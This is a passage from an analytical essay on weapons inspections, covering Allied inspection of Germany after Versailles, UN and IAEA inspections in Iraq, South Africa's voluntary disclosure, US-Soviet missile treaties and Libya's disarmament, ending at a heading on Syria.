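The inspectors did much better inside Germany. They made more than 2,000 visits in a "general inspection" from September 1924 to January 1925, and Tanner reports that they found Germany in compliance in 95 percent of cases. It is hard to judge from this figure how serious the other 5 percent were, because a missing document and a secret General Staff could each count as one case. In January 1925 the Allies told Germany that it had reconstituted the General Staff, was training short-term recruits and still had surplus weapons. A fuller note in June listed 13 violations, which together would allow Germany to rebuild a mass army.

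The commission's own report, published the same month, gave readers no reason to think that Germany was fully disarmed. According to the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925), the commission accused the Germans of obstructing inspectors, concealing surplus arms and secretly giving young people military training.

### What the Allied governments did about it

In the terms of the formula for assurance, the Allies had much the same evidence from the start but different priors. At a conference in San Remo in April 1920, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, said he did not doubt the German government's good faith but thought it was too weak to meet the deadlines. The French premier, Millerand, replied that the Germans had constantly lied and cheated. The inspectors were divided too. That summer Bingham could point to only one definite violation of the disarmament clauses, the manufacture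 of some guns at Essen, while the fortifications section reported what looked like calculated delay.

Threats sometimes worked. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr unless Germany accepted their demands on disarmament and reparations. By the autumn Germany had carried out most of the military terms.

France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 over unpaid reparations. Germany responded by refusing to cooperate with any inspection that included French or Belgian officers. The British would not continue without their allies, and inspectors made only three visits in all of 1923. The occupation, the strongest use of force in the period, therefore left the Allies knowing less about German arms.

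Inspections resumed properly only after the Allies combined an ultimatum with an offer to end them. In May 1924 they gave Germany 30 days to accept their demands. In June the new French premier, Herriot, and his British counterpart, Ramsay MacDonald, promised that the inspectors would leave once Germany had met five conditions. Germany agreed to the general inspection on the last day of the ultimatum.

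The results gave the Allies grounds to keep troops in the northern Rhineland after January 1925, when they were due to leave. In October 1925 the arms maker Krupp at last began to demolish its gun works, and in November an Allied military committee reported "genuine efforts" to disarm. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the troops, because Germany was also negotiating the Locarno Pact, a set of agreements to secure its western borders, and its relations with France and Britain were improving quickly.

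After the Locarno treaties, the Allies gave up most of their leverage. They left the northern Rhineland by the end of January 1926, before Germany had settled the remaining complaints about the General Staff, the police and the secret military associations. During 1926 inspectors reported new violations, including work on fortifications in the east. In December, days after the Manchester Guardian revealed Germany's military work in the Soviet Union, the Allies agreed to withdraw the inspection commission, and they kept to that decision even after the Soviets confirmed the work. The inspectors left on January 31, 1927. Morgan wrote that the Allies withdrew them, despite known violations, in return for Locarno.

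### Watching Germany without inspectors

The League of Nations, the international body founded after the war, could have ordered investigations in Germany after 1927 but never did. The Allies relied on military attachés, secret sources, newspapers and company catalogs, and learned a surprising amount from them. A British staff report of January 1930 listed eight kinds of violation and noted that the German defense ministry's telephone directory had a section called "Generalstab", or General Staff. Two years later the British attaché in Berlin described an anti-tank gun with a wooden barrel and a largely steel carriage, which a regiment could turn into a working weapon in a few hours.

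Burns and Urquidi conclude that these ordinary sources were as reliable as the commission. They may be underrating the commission, since the attachés started with seven years of its findings and were watching a government that hid less and less. Still, the attachés' success counts against the claim that a right of entry was essential. In 1927 Germany also agreed to let Allied technical experts visit 28 fortifications it had promised to demolish, and they confirmed that it had done so, which shows that consent was enough for checking a short, agreed list.

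Germany did not rush to rearm when the inspectors left. The historian Berenice Carroll, whom Burns and Urquidi cite, studied the army's mobilization plans and found no significant acceleration. She attributed this partly to domestic law, moral opposition to rearmament and the continuing risk of detection and sanctions. The commission's earlier work probably also slowed rearmament, because Germany could not quickly replace the weapons and factories it had lost. In 1931 the army had only ten tanks in operation and 70 military aircraft. After Hitler decided in 1933 to triple the army's size, a shortage of equipment helped delay the expansion for about 18 months.

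Events in the same year showed what the Allies had lost by giving up inspections. France compiled a dossier on German rearmament, and the British War Office agreed with about 90 percent of it. But the British government was trying to save a disarmament conference in Geneva and did not want to accuse Germany before the League. The foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, also told the French that most of Britain's information came from secret sources and could not be used as proof. Inspectors could have supplied evidence that governments could show in public, but it might not have changed the outcome, since the Allies had plenty of official evidence in 1925 and 1926 and still withdrew.

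The evidence therefore points mainly to a failure of enforcement. The inspectors missed important work abroad and could never say how many weapons remained hidden, but their governments knew enough to act and chose not to. The inspections gave good assurance that Germany had no army able to attack France in the 1920s, but very little assurance that it was obeying every term of the treaty.

### What occupation added in 1945

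After the Second World War the Allies occupied all of Germany, and the German state and its armed forces ceased to exist. Tanner observes that the victors then did not need Versailles-style arms control. They also no longer needed a German government to supply lists or escorts.

When the Allies occupied Germany after the Second World War, they obtained German files that settled questions about intentions that factory visits could not. A Krupp memorandum recorded an agreement with the defense ministry in January 1922 "jointly to circumvent" the treaty. The files also showed that the army had remained weak. In March 1933 its commanders reported that they had enough ammunition for only 14 days of fighting against Poland.

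These files were valuable mostly to historians, because they came to light long after the Allies could have used them to stop German rearmament. They were also incomplete. More than 20 years after the occupation began, Burns and Urquidi thought it unlikely that anyone would ever establish how many men Germany had trained illegally or how many weapons it had kept.

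## Iraq before, during and after coercive inspection

UN inspectors left Iraq on March 18, 2003, and American troops took Baghdad in April, less than a month later, so the occupiers could begin checking the inspectors' last findings almost at once. In Germany, 18 years passed between the departure of the Allied inspectors and the capture of the German files. Iraq had also gone through nearly every arrangement between consent and force in about fifteen years, most of them under one ruler, Saddam Hussein, which removes some of the differences that make comparisons between countries unreliable.

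| Period | Inspectors | Right of entry | Pressure behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1991 | IAEA | Declared nuclear material and sites | No penalty fixed in advance |
| 1991–98 | UNSCOM and a special IAEA team | Any site at any time | Sanctions and the threat of renewed war |
| End of 1998 to November 2002 | None | None | Sanctions |
| November 2002 to March 2003 | UNMOVIC and the IAEA | Any site, usually without notice | Threat of invasion |
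| 2003–04 | Iraq Survey Group | Unlimited | Military occupation |

### What safeguards missed before 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and requires these states to accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks on their nuclear material. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Disarming of Iraq*, the agency detected no problems before 1991 and affirmed that Iraq had not diverted its declared material to military use. Many people took this to mean Iraq had no weapons program.

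Iraq was trying to build a nuclear bomb. Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* traces the effort using Iraqi records that American-led forces captured in 2003. In June 1981 Israel bombed a French-supplied reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Saddam responded by putting more resources into the nuclear program and telling his scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help, which might alert intelligence agencies. They tried several ways of enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that a bomb needs, and by January 1986 one method had worked on a small scale. In 1987 they formed a bomb-building group at Tuwaitha. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to finish a weapon within six months.

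The IAEA's finding covered only declared material, so it gave outsiders no information about undeclared enrichment work. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the agency, compared it to "a beat cop with a blindfold." Part of the problem was that the terms Iraq had consented to kept inspectors mostly at declared sites. But intelligence services, which did not need Iraq's consent, did little better. Israel first heard about the secret enrichment program in 1989, and its extent surprised the United States after the 1991 war. The Israeli air strike had probably made detection harder by driving the work underground, although Pauly notes that it also made Iraq give up the plutonium route to a bomb and large-scale enrichment with centrifuges.

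### Resolution 687 and its inspectors

An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991. On April 3 the UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. Iraq had 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons capability and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometers, and then had to give them all up. It also had to admit inspectors "anytime, anywhere" and accept long-term monitoring.

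The Council kept comprehensive trade sanctions in place until Iraq complied. They were a heavy burden for a country that had imported 70 percent of its food, medicine and agricultural chemicals. A breach of the resolution would also end the ceasefire.

The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), first led by the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, to deal with chemical and biological weapons and missiles. An IAEA Action Team handled nuclear work, but only UNSCOM could authorize visits to undeclared sites. Both bodies had permanent staff and borrowed experts from governments for particular inspections. Nearly all the nuclear weapons specialists had worked on secret weapons technology in their own countries.

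Hatt (2001), in *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, reports that UNSCOM destroyed or made harmless 48 Scud missiles, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make them. Hatt, a British defense official who served as an UNSCOM commissioner, adds that this was more than the coalition's bombing had destroyed.

But the totals mostly do not measure detection. Hans Blix, who led the later inspectorate UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that Iraq had itself declared nearly all of these weapons, or inspectors had found them at declared sites (Blix 2003, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*). Inspectors had supervised most of the destruction by the end of 1993, and for many years afterwards neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC made a significant find of weapons. UNSCOM did uncover the history and extent of Iraq's weapons programs, with what Blix called "great skill".

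### How inspectors found the nuclear program

Iraq's first declaration was false. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and a senior figure in the weapons programs, persuaded him to declare only what the UN and the IAEA already knew. In the spring of 1991, Kamel gave the same instruction to the scientist preparing the nuclear disclosure.

The Action Team found proof of a weapons program within a few months. The best-known discovery came in September 1991, when American intelligence directed inspectors to a building that contained documents on the program. Armed Iraqis stopped the unarmed inspectors from taking the papers out of the car park, and the inspectors refused to leave without them. The standoff lasted about a week. The team's leaders, David Kay and Robert Gallucci, feared that combat-trained colleagues would fight back if beaten, so they asked the Iraqis to beat only the two of them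 if they beat anyone. Ekéus kept the Security Council informed, and Iraq let the inspectors leave with the documents after the Council issued an ultimatum.

This episode is good evidence that coercive power can increase detection. Iraq had formally agreed to unlimited access and the inspectors were already inside the site, but they needed an outside threat to keep the files they found. They also needed the American tip to know which building held them.

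Further admissions followed a pattern that American officials called "cheat and retreat". Iraqi officials acknowledged a planned centrifuge plant at Al-Furat and a weapons research site at Al-Atheer after inspectors confronted them with evidence. Kay's team told them to either explain Al-Atheer's purpose better or have its eight buildings destroyed, and Saddam allowed the destruction.

The threat of punishment also led to elaborate concealment. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge program, had to hide what its laboratory at Rashdiya had been used for. He had the building stripped to its frame, the topsoil removed and an exact copy built with no detectable traces of enriched uranium. Inspectors with full access to the right site would still have found nothing.

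### How inspectors found the biological program

The biological program took much longer to find because it needed less equipment and left fewer visible signs. UNSCOM made progress through material accounting. According to The Conversation, inspectors compared what Iraq had imported and produced with what it had used or eliminated. If suppliers' records show that a country bought 100 tons of a material, and it can document using 60 and destroying 25, the other 15 tons need an explanation.

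In April 1995 UNSCOM reported that it suspected Iraq of hiding a biological weapons program. In a meeting Saddam recorded that May, his deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, warned that the gap in Iraq's account was too large for France and Russia to defend, and recommended admitting that there had been a program. Kamel asked how Iraq could close the question of "the 17 tons". Pauly takes this to mean biological agents, though it may have meant growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria. In July Iraq admitted the program but denied putting any agents into weapons.

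On August 7 Kamel fled to Jordan, where he told UN inspectors and American intelligence officers that Iraq had produced biological warheads for Scud missiles in 1990. He also described the crash nuclear program and a secret purchasing network in Europe. Officials in Baghdad listed everything Kamel knew, and Iraq then admitted all of it. The officials packed documents, microfiches, computer disks and videotapes into boxes, locked the boxes in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm, and on August 18 hinted to inspectors that they should look there.

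Dick Cheney, the American vice president from 2001, later cited the episode as evidence that people often learn more from defections than from inspections, but the order of events only partly supports him. UNSCOM's accounting had already forced Iraq to admit the program a month before Kamel left, while his defection exposed the weapons and brought out the records. The case also gives limited support to those who stress the power of entry. UNSCOM had the right to go anywhere for four years before Iraq admitted the program, and the decisive information came from foreign sales records and a member of Saddam's family. Inspectors in Iraq still contributed, because the sales records showed a gap only when compared with what Iraq could account for.

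### Weapons that Iraq could not prove it had destroyed

Just after the war, Saddam ordered scientists to resume the centrifuge program. The threat of renewed force in Resolution 687 changed his mind. According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center seminar announcement, the regime secretly destroyed its banned weapons in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programs soon afterwards. It also destroyed many of the records. In a later review, the CIA concluded that Iraqi leaders had hoped to make their false declarations correct "in a legalistic sense", so that inspectors would find nothing and leave.

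Coercion had therefore achieved much of the intended disarmament, but nobody outside the regime could tell. Material accounting can show that a missile is missing, but not whether its owner hid it or destroyed it. When Iraq later tried to prove that it had destroyed the weapons, it had little convincing evidence and continued to hide some of that evidence. It concealed records of what happened to its Scud propellant because they would have shown that Iraq once made its own oxidizer, the chemical that lets rocket fuel burn.

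In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) lists six lessons from his work as a nuclear inspector. The first is that nobody should destroy evidence before a thorough analysis. Inspectors could have supervised the destruction of Iraq's weapons in 1991 and counted them, but only if Iraq had first admitted having them.

### Why threats did not produce candor

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains Iraq's behavior by the choice its leaders faced. Sanctions would stay in place if they kept denying past violations, but revealing more would confirm that they had lied, which also made sanctions unlikely to be lifted.

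A calculation shows why even a reasonable observer could respond this way. Suppose that after a clean report, an observer puts the chance that Iraq has hidden weapons at only 2.2 percent. Iraq then admits to a large program that the inspectors had missed for years, and the observer lowers their estimate of the chance that inspectors would find hidden weapons from 80 to 30 percent. Given the same clean report, the chance that Iraq has hidden weapons is now 7.2 percent. If the admission also convinces the observer that there was a 50 percent chance of hidden weapons before the report, the figure rises to 41 percent.

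Something like this happened after Kamel's defection, when Western analysts took the newly revealed material as proof of how well Iraq could deceive them. Captured documents and interviews later led the CIA to conclude that Iraq's main concealment operations had ended in 1995 and that the chicken farm was a genuine, if face-saving, attempt to come clean. In a review dated January 2006, the CIA blamed analysts for not looking at events through an "Iraqi prism". The National Security Archive (2012), a research organization in Washington, obtained the review, and Time quotes its warning that analysts give great weight to knowing that a party has been an effective deceiver.

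Braut-Hegghammer adds that the regime had trouble controlling its own officials, who feared that a new disclosure would anger Saddam even when he had authorized it. According to the Belfer Center announcement, Iraqi officials kept acting as if they had something to hide after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. An inspector could not know whether an evasive official was hiding a weapon or was afraid of being punished.

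Pauly accepts much of this but thinks it blames Baghdad too much. In his account, the main obstacle was that Iraq had no promise of relief, because its leaders came to believe that the United States would punish them whatever they did. In a recording from August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years, and hoped that the Council would lift sanctions immediately, but the Council did not. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops toward Kuwait to create a crisis that he could trade for sanctions relief, but he had to back down.

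American policy gave Saddam good reason for his suspicions. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. In October 1998 Congress made removing Saddam's government official policy. Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

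Iraq's situation matched the inspection game in which a party expects the full penalty whether or not it complies, so even certain detection gives it no reason to comply. Ekéus later said his strategy could work only if the Security Council could credibly promise to lift sanctions once Iraq had disarmed, and that American politics made this impossible.

The recordings are persuasive because Saddam was talking to his closest advisers rather than to foreigners. In 1998 he told them that Iraq had no hidden weapons left, "not even one screw", and the later search of the country broadly confirmed this. There is less support for the explanation many people came to believe after 2003, that Saddam kept up the appearance of having weapons to deter Iran, Israel or rebels at home. Pauly found no new evidence for it in the records.

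### The case that force made the inspections work

Several turning points support the view that force mattered. Iraq abandoned its plan to rebuild the centrifuge program because it feared another war. It released the documents in the car park after an ultimatum. Ekéus often made Iraq give way by presenting threats at the right moment. The Conversation notes that governments carried out fewer air strikes than they threatened. Without this pressure, Iraq would probably have kept more of its weapons and admitted fewer inspectors.

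Hatt adds that threats need united governments behind them, though he wanted "carrots" as well as "sticks". He thinks UNSCOM worked less well once the Security Council visibly split, with some members wanting to trade with Iraq again. He also believed that Iraq had tried from the beginning to keep as much of its weapons capability as it could. He was writing in 2001, before the Iraqi records were captured, and they suggest that this was true of the first months but not of most of the decade.

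Others reply that the threats of the 1990s were too weak, because Saddam passed the hardship of sanctions on to ordinary Iraqis and doubted that the United States would risk casualties. The recordings partly support this view. Saddam expected bombing in 1998 but thought a full-scale war unlikely. When a full-scale war became likely in 2002, he let inspectors back in. Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain this decision.

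Stronger threats could therefore get inspectors into Iraqi sites, but they could not restore the records Iraq had destroyed in 1991. Force also ended the inspections it was supposed to help, as it had when France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923. Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, promised to resume in November when the United States and Britain threatened to attack, and then went back on its promise. The inspectors left on December 16, just before four days of American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to have them back for almost four years.

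### Four years without inspectors

UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. It had relied on staff and information from national governments, which exposed it to accusations of spying that Iraq publicized. In 1999 the Security Council replaced it with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which prepared for inspections and studied Iraq from outside the country.

Foreign observers did badly in Iraq, though they had done well in Germany after the inspectors left in 1927. American and British officials claimed that Iraq had bought uranium from Niger between 1999 and 2001, and the CIA judged that aluminum tubes found in Iraq were for enriching uranium. New Lines Magazine reports that inspectors later showed the documents behind the Niger claim to be forgeries and the tubes to be parts for small rockets that Iraq could legally have. Blix thought that intelligence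 from governments was the least useful of the inspectors' sources after 1998. Much of it came from defectors, who knew little about Iraq's current activities and had a reason to tell agencies what they wanted to hear.

Kamel's defection had been valuable because inspectors could check his information in Iraq and confront officials with it. With no inspectors in the country, a false story could go uncorrected for years. Western governments now believed Iraq had a nuclear program when it did not, after missing the real one it had before 1991.

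### What UNMOVIC could conclude in March 2003

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a last chance to disarm. It did not adopt the Carnegie plan for inspectors with their own army, but American troops were gathering in the region. UNMOVIC and the IAEA began work on November 27. Before they left, UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA made 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The total of 968 comes to almost nine a day, compared with 28 a day in Germany in the 1920s.

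The IAEA (2003) reported that its inspectors had entered more than 1,600 buildings, nearly always without notice. UNMOVIC used radar to look for buried structures and took more than 300 chemical and biological samples. By early 2003 it had screened three-quarters of the samples. It told the Security Council that the results were consistent with Iraq's declarations, though it did not know "every cave and corner" of the country.

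The IAEA reached a fairly strong conclusion on nuclear weapons. On March 7 ElBaradei told the Council that the agency had found no "evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its program. Kelley goes further, writing that the agency thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear program.

UNMOVIC had to be more cautious. In June, Blix told the Council that its inspectors had found no evidence of continued or resumed weapons programs, or significant quantities of banned items. The exception was the Al Samoud 2 missile, which exceeded the permitted range. Iraq had declared 75 deployed, and inspectors had supervised the destruction of 50 before they left.

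Blix also said that the long list of unaccounted-for items was no shorter. He warned against concluding that a weapon existed just because nobody could account for it. But he added that without the weapons or convincing evidence of their destruction, the world could not be confident that Iraq's past programs were over. Apart from the missiles, UNMOVIC therefore could not say whether Iraq had banned weapons.

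The two inspectorates were looking for violations of very different sizes. A nuclear program needs large plants, and inspectors had spent the early 1990s finding and dismantling Iraq's. A few warheads filled with anthrax could fit in a garage and still threaten a neighboring country. Suppose an observer initially gave each violation a 50 percent chance, and inspectors had a 95 percent chance of finding a revived nuclear program but only a 40 percent chance of finding a small biological store. If the inspectors found neither, the observer should lower the estimate to about 5 percent for the nuclear program but only to about 38 percent for the biological store.

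In the last six weeks of inspections, Iraq tried to fill the gaps by offering explanations, opening inquiries and digging up places where it said it had destroyed weapons. Officials recovered old bombs at the Al-Aziziyah firing range, and UNMOVIC (2003) reported anthrax DNA in liquid from two of them. This supported Iraq's claim that it had disposed of biological bombs there, but could not show how many it had made. Iraq also named many people who had taken part in destroying weapons in 1991. UNMOVIC had time to interview only a handful, and Blix thought fear of the regime made every interview less credible.

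The threat of war that had brought the inspectors into Iraq also limited how long they could stay. The Pentagon told the White House that its troops could not remain ready for war through the summer heat, so it would be better to attack in the spring. The inspectors had less than four months. By February, Iraqi officials had stopped believing that cooperation mattered. One of them told Blix over dinner that war was coming and that "nothing you or we can do will stop it". He was probably right, since Pauly quotes President Bush saying privately in March that American forces would go in even if Saddam left the country.

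### What occupation settled and what it left open

The Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American body with British and Australian members, searched the country from mid-2003 until September 2004. The Carnegie Endowment put the group's staff at 1,300 to 1,400, of whom only 200 to 300 were actively searching for weapons. The group could go anywhere in occupied Iraq, as the Acronym Institute notes, and didn't need to negotiate with an Iraqi government. It could also question senior officials in custody and read the regime's files.

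The group's first leader was David Kay, who had been in the car park in 1991. In October 2003 he reported finding a secret network of laboratories with equipment suitable for chemical and biological weapons research, but no weapons or active weapons programs. His successor, Charles Duelfer, had been deputy chairman of UNSCOM. According to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*, he told the U.S. Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear program after the 1991 war.

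The inspectors of 2003 were therefore right to report no sign of revived programs. That does not show they would have found a hidden store, because even a careless search correctly finds nothing when nothing is there. The Survey Group made their result much more believable by learning when and why Iraq had disposed of its weapons, from people and records that UNMOVIC could not reach while Saddam was in power.

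The occupation did not settle every question about Iraq's weapons. In The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Duelfer wrote that Iraq had no "militarily significant" stocks of chemical or biological agents when American forces reached Baghdad, which is narrower than saying it had none. American soldiers later found abandoned chemical munitions, some of which injured them. The old problem of accounting for quantities from the early 1990s also remained. When a former inspector asked captured Iraqi scientists about those quantities, they were surprised, because they had assumed such questions were only a pretext for overthrowing Saddam.

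Saddam's plans are harder still to establish, because he never had the chance to decide whether to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended. Duelfer called the absence of weapons in 2003 only one point on a long curve, and noted that Iraq still had a limited number of banned missiles that could have given Saddam the option of using such weapons later.

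## States that agreed to be inspected, and what was found later

South Africa had destroyed its nuclear weapons and most of the records before it invited inspectors to examine the program. Iraq also destroyed weapons and records in secret, but after inspections had begun there in 1991. Inspectors had a clear picture of the South African program within six months, while Iraq failed for twelve years to prove that its weapons were gone. Inspectors had far greater formal powers in Iraq, so those powers can't explain the difference. South Africa may have succeeded because it wanted to be believed and acted accordingly.

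Even a government with something to hide wants to be believed, so good behavior proves little until later evidence confirms it. In South Africa, Libya and Syria, that evidence came when new rulers took over, with little reason to keep the old government's secrets.

### South Africa's invitation in 1993

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material. The list included a large stock of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs, but South Africa did not have to explain what it was for. Forden (2018) writes in *Designing Denuclearization Regimes* that inspectors wondered why so much of it was in metal form but kept their suspicions to themselves. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them.

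South Africa then offered the IAEA full access "to any location or facility associated with the former nuclear weapons programme", and case-by-case access to other places. It granted every request, according to Kelley, the weapons engineer who investigated the bombs for the agency. His investigation took about 30 person-days in the field. The inspectors rented cars and chose their own hotels.

The two sides agreed on two limits beforehand. Inspectors could not ask who abroad had supplied the program, because the answers could have exposed people and companies to prosecution for breaking sanctions. They also could not ask about the military systems that might have carried the bombs. Kelley thought both limits reasonable and says they did not hinder the inspectors. Forden is more worried about hidden suppliers in general, because inspectors who can't check imports will find it much harder to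 account for all of a country's material.

Inspectors took far longer to check the uranium than the bombs. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into a small enriched product and a large quantity of leftovers, called tails. The plant's intake of uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, should equal the total in the product, in the tails and stuck in the machinery. South Africa used an unusual process that left an unexpectedly large amount in the machinery, and the tails also had to be measured. If a plant has produced 100 tonnes of tails and inspectors misjudge the share of uranium-235 in them by 0.025 percentage points, their accounts will be wrong by 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is the IAEA's "significant quantity" for highly enriched uranium.

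Forden reports that inspectors in South Africa gave up on balancing the uranium figures for the whole country. They worked instead from the daily operating logs of the plant that had made the bomb-grade uranium, and examined surviving fragments of the weapons. They concluded that the plant's output was consistent with the weapons program South Africa had described, which is a weaker finding than that no uranium was missing.

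The IAEA finished checking the correctness of South Africa's first declaration in 1995. It did not conclude until 2010 that all the nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for, and its work on some of the waste went on until 2012. By Forden's count, fully verifying the uranium balance took 18 years. South Africa's cooperation saved inspectors from searching for the program, but it couldn't do much to speed up measuring thousands of drums and barrels.

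South Africa consented to inspection about as freely as a government can. It had broken no agreement with the IAEA, and nobody was threatening to attack it. But it had strong reasons to cooperate, since it had been under sanctions for years and was going through radical political change. It also gained from being trusted, because the IAEA let it keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under ordinary inspection.

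The African National Congress, which the apartheid government had banned for thirty years, came to power in 1994. The new ministers could question the same scientists and had good reason to expose any hidden bomb, but none has come to light. This supports the inspectors' finding, though the destruction of the records limited what the new government could learn.

Outsiders can no longer recheck the inspectors' work in detail. Kelley writes that the IAEA lost its files on day-to-day operations in South Africa in the late 1990s, and that when some of them turned up in 2008, they were shredded. Most of the remaining records are summary reports for policymakers, so anyone who relies on the finding today has to trust the agency's judgment.

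### Missile inspections that each side could return

The United States and the Soviet Union each admitted the other's inspectors because it wanted to send its own, though they did not trust each other the way the world came to trust South Africa. Their consent was binding because treaties set out the details.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each country listed its missiles and where it kept them. Inspectors first counted the listed missiles, then watched them being destroyed and checked that the sites had closed. By 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles. Inspectors continued short-notice visits for another ten years to check that neither country had brought any back.

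The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which took effect in 1994, and New START, which replaced it in 2011, limited long-range weapons instead of banning them, so inspectors had to count weapons the owners could legally keep.

| Treaty | Short-notice visits a year for each side | Minimum notice before arrival | What inspectors checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 20 for three years, 15 for five, then 10 for five | 16 hours | That no banned missiles or launchers remained at listed sites |
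| START | 15 to check declared data and 10 to count warheads, plus other types | 16 hours | Missiles, launchers and bombers, and that a missile carried no more warheads than its type allowed |
| New START | 18 | 32 hours | The same weapons, and the actual number of warheads on a chosen missile |

The notice periods gave hosts less time to prepare a site than it may seem, because inspectors announced only that they were coming to the country. Under the INF Treaty, they named the site after they landed, and the host then had nine hours to get them there. A base could not easily remove a regiment of missiles in that time, especially with satellites overhead.

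Under New START, inspectors chose a missile at the base, and the host opened its nose section with covers over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and has put too many warheads on 40 of them. If inspectors check ten missiles a year at random, they have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of those. If only one missile is overloaded, their chance of finding it is 2.5 percent. Such a low chance was acceptable because one extra warhead would hardly matter to a country with more than a thousand.

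The United States and the Soviet Union also limited what they would let each other see. Early in 1987 American negotiators proposed inspections at any time and in any place. They retreated when Moscow showed signs of accepting, because American agencies and companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their plants. The final INF Treaty allowed short-notice visits only to listed sites, and each government relied on satellites and other intelligence to monitor the rest of the other's territory. The treaty also let American inspectors live outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for up to 13 years. The factory still made a legal missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. The inspectors could examine large containers leaving the factory but could not walk around inside it.

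After communist governments fell in Eastern Europe, it emerged in 1990 that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23 missiles, a type the INF Treaty had eliminated from the Soviet arsenal. Moscow said it had transferred them before signing the treaty, but Washington accused it of bad faith. The missiles were few compared with the 2,692 destroyed under the treaty, but Soviet negotiators had not mentioned them, and inspectors had no right to look for them in those countries' armies. Much worse came out in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that Moscow had continued a large biological weapons program despite the 1972 convention banning such weapons. That convention had no inspections, but biological work is also much easier to hide than missiles, so inspections may not explain the whole difference.

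Reciprocal consent lasts only while both sides value what they get from it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, and the accusation rested on American intelligence. The United States left the treaty in 2019. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, during its war in Ukraine. It suspended its participation in the treaty the next year, and was evidently willing to give up its own inspections of American bases.

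### Libya after 2003 and after 2011

In December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs. Kelley calls the decision voluntary but links it to the invasion of Iraq earlier that year, and Forden says that Libya acted under American pressure. Libya had received no ultimatum like Iraq's, but Gaddafi had just seen Saddam Hussein overthrown after failing to convince Washington that he had disarmed. According to Kelley, Libya's nuclear program was also failing, so Gaddafi was giving up less than it seemed.

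Western intelligence agencies already knew a lot about Libya's dealings with the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Kelley says everyone was still surprised that Libya had received drawings and instructions for building a nuclear bomb. IAEA staff could check the uranium work themselves, but most could not look at a weapon design. The member states therefore agreed that two inspectors with security clearances, from two nuclear-armed countries, would study the drawings and search Libya for workshops that could make the parts.

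The United States shipped more than 55,000 pounds of nuclear equipment and documents from Libya to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It even removed a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. South Africa, by contrast, had kept enough uranium for several bombs. Kelley attributes the difference to how much other governments trusted each country, which the IAEA does not decide.

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in early 2004. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and more than 3,500 empty aerial bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that countries keep to the convention, watched Libya crush the bombs within weeks. But Libya had destroyed only about half of the mustard agent when an uprising began in February 2011.

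Rebels overthrew Gaddafi that year. In November the new government told the OPCW about chemical weapons that he had not declared. Inspectors visited in January 2012 and found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent, most of them artillery shells. The hidden stock contained much less agent than the declared one, but it was more dangerous for its size because the shells were already loaded, while Gaddafi had declared bulk agent and empty bombs.

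His declaration was therefore largely correct but incomplete. For seven years after he made it, outsiders had little public reason to doubt it, and Libya was a standard example of successful disarmament by agreement. No comparable nuclear find became public after 2011, possibly because intelligence agencies had independent information about the nuclear smuggling network to compare with Libya's account. An old store of shells left no such evidence. Gaddafi gave up expensive programs that foreigners already knew about because he wanted to be believed, but he held on to a small stock that he thought he could keep.

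### Syria before and after Assad

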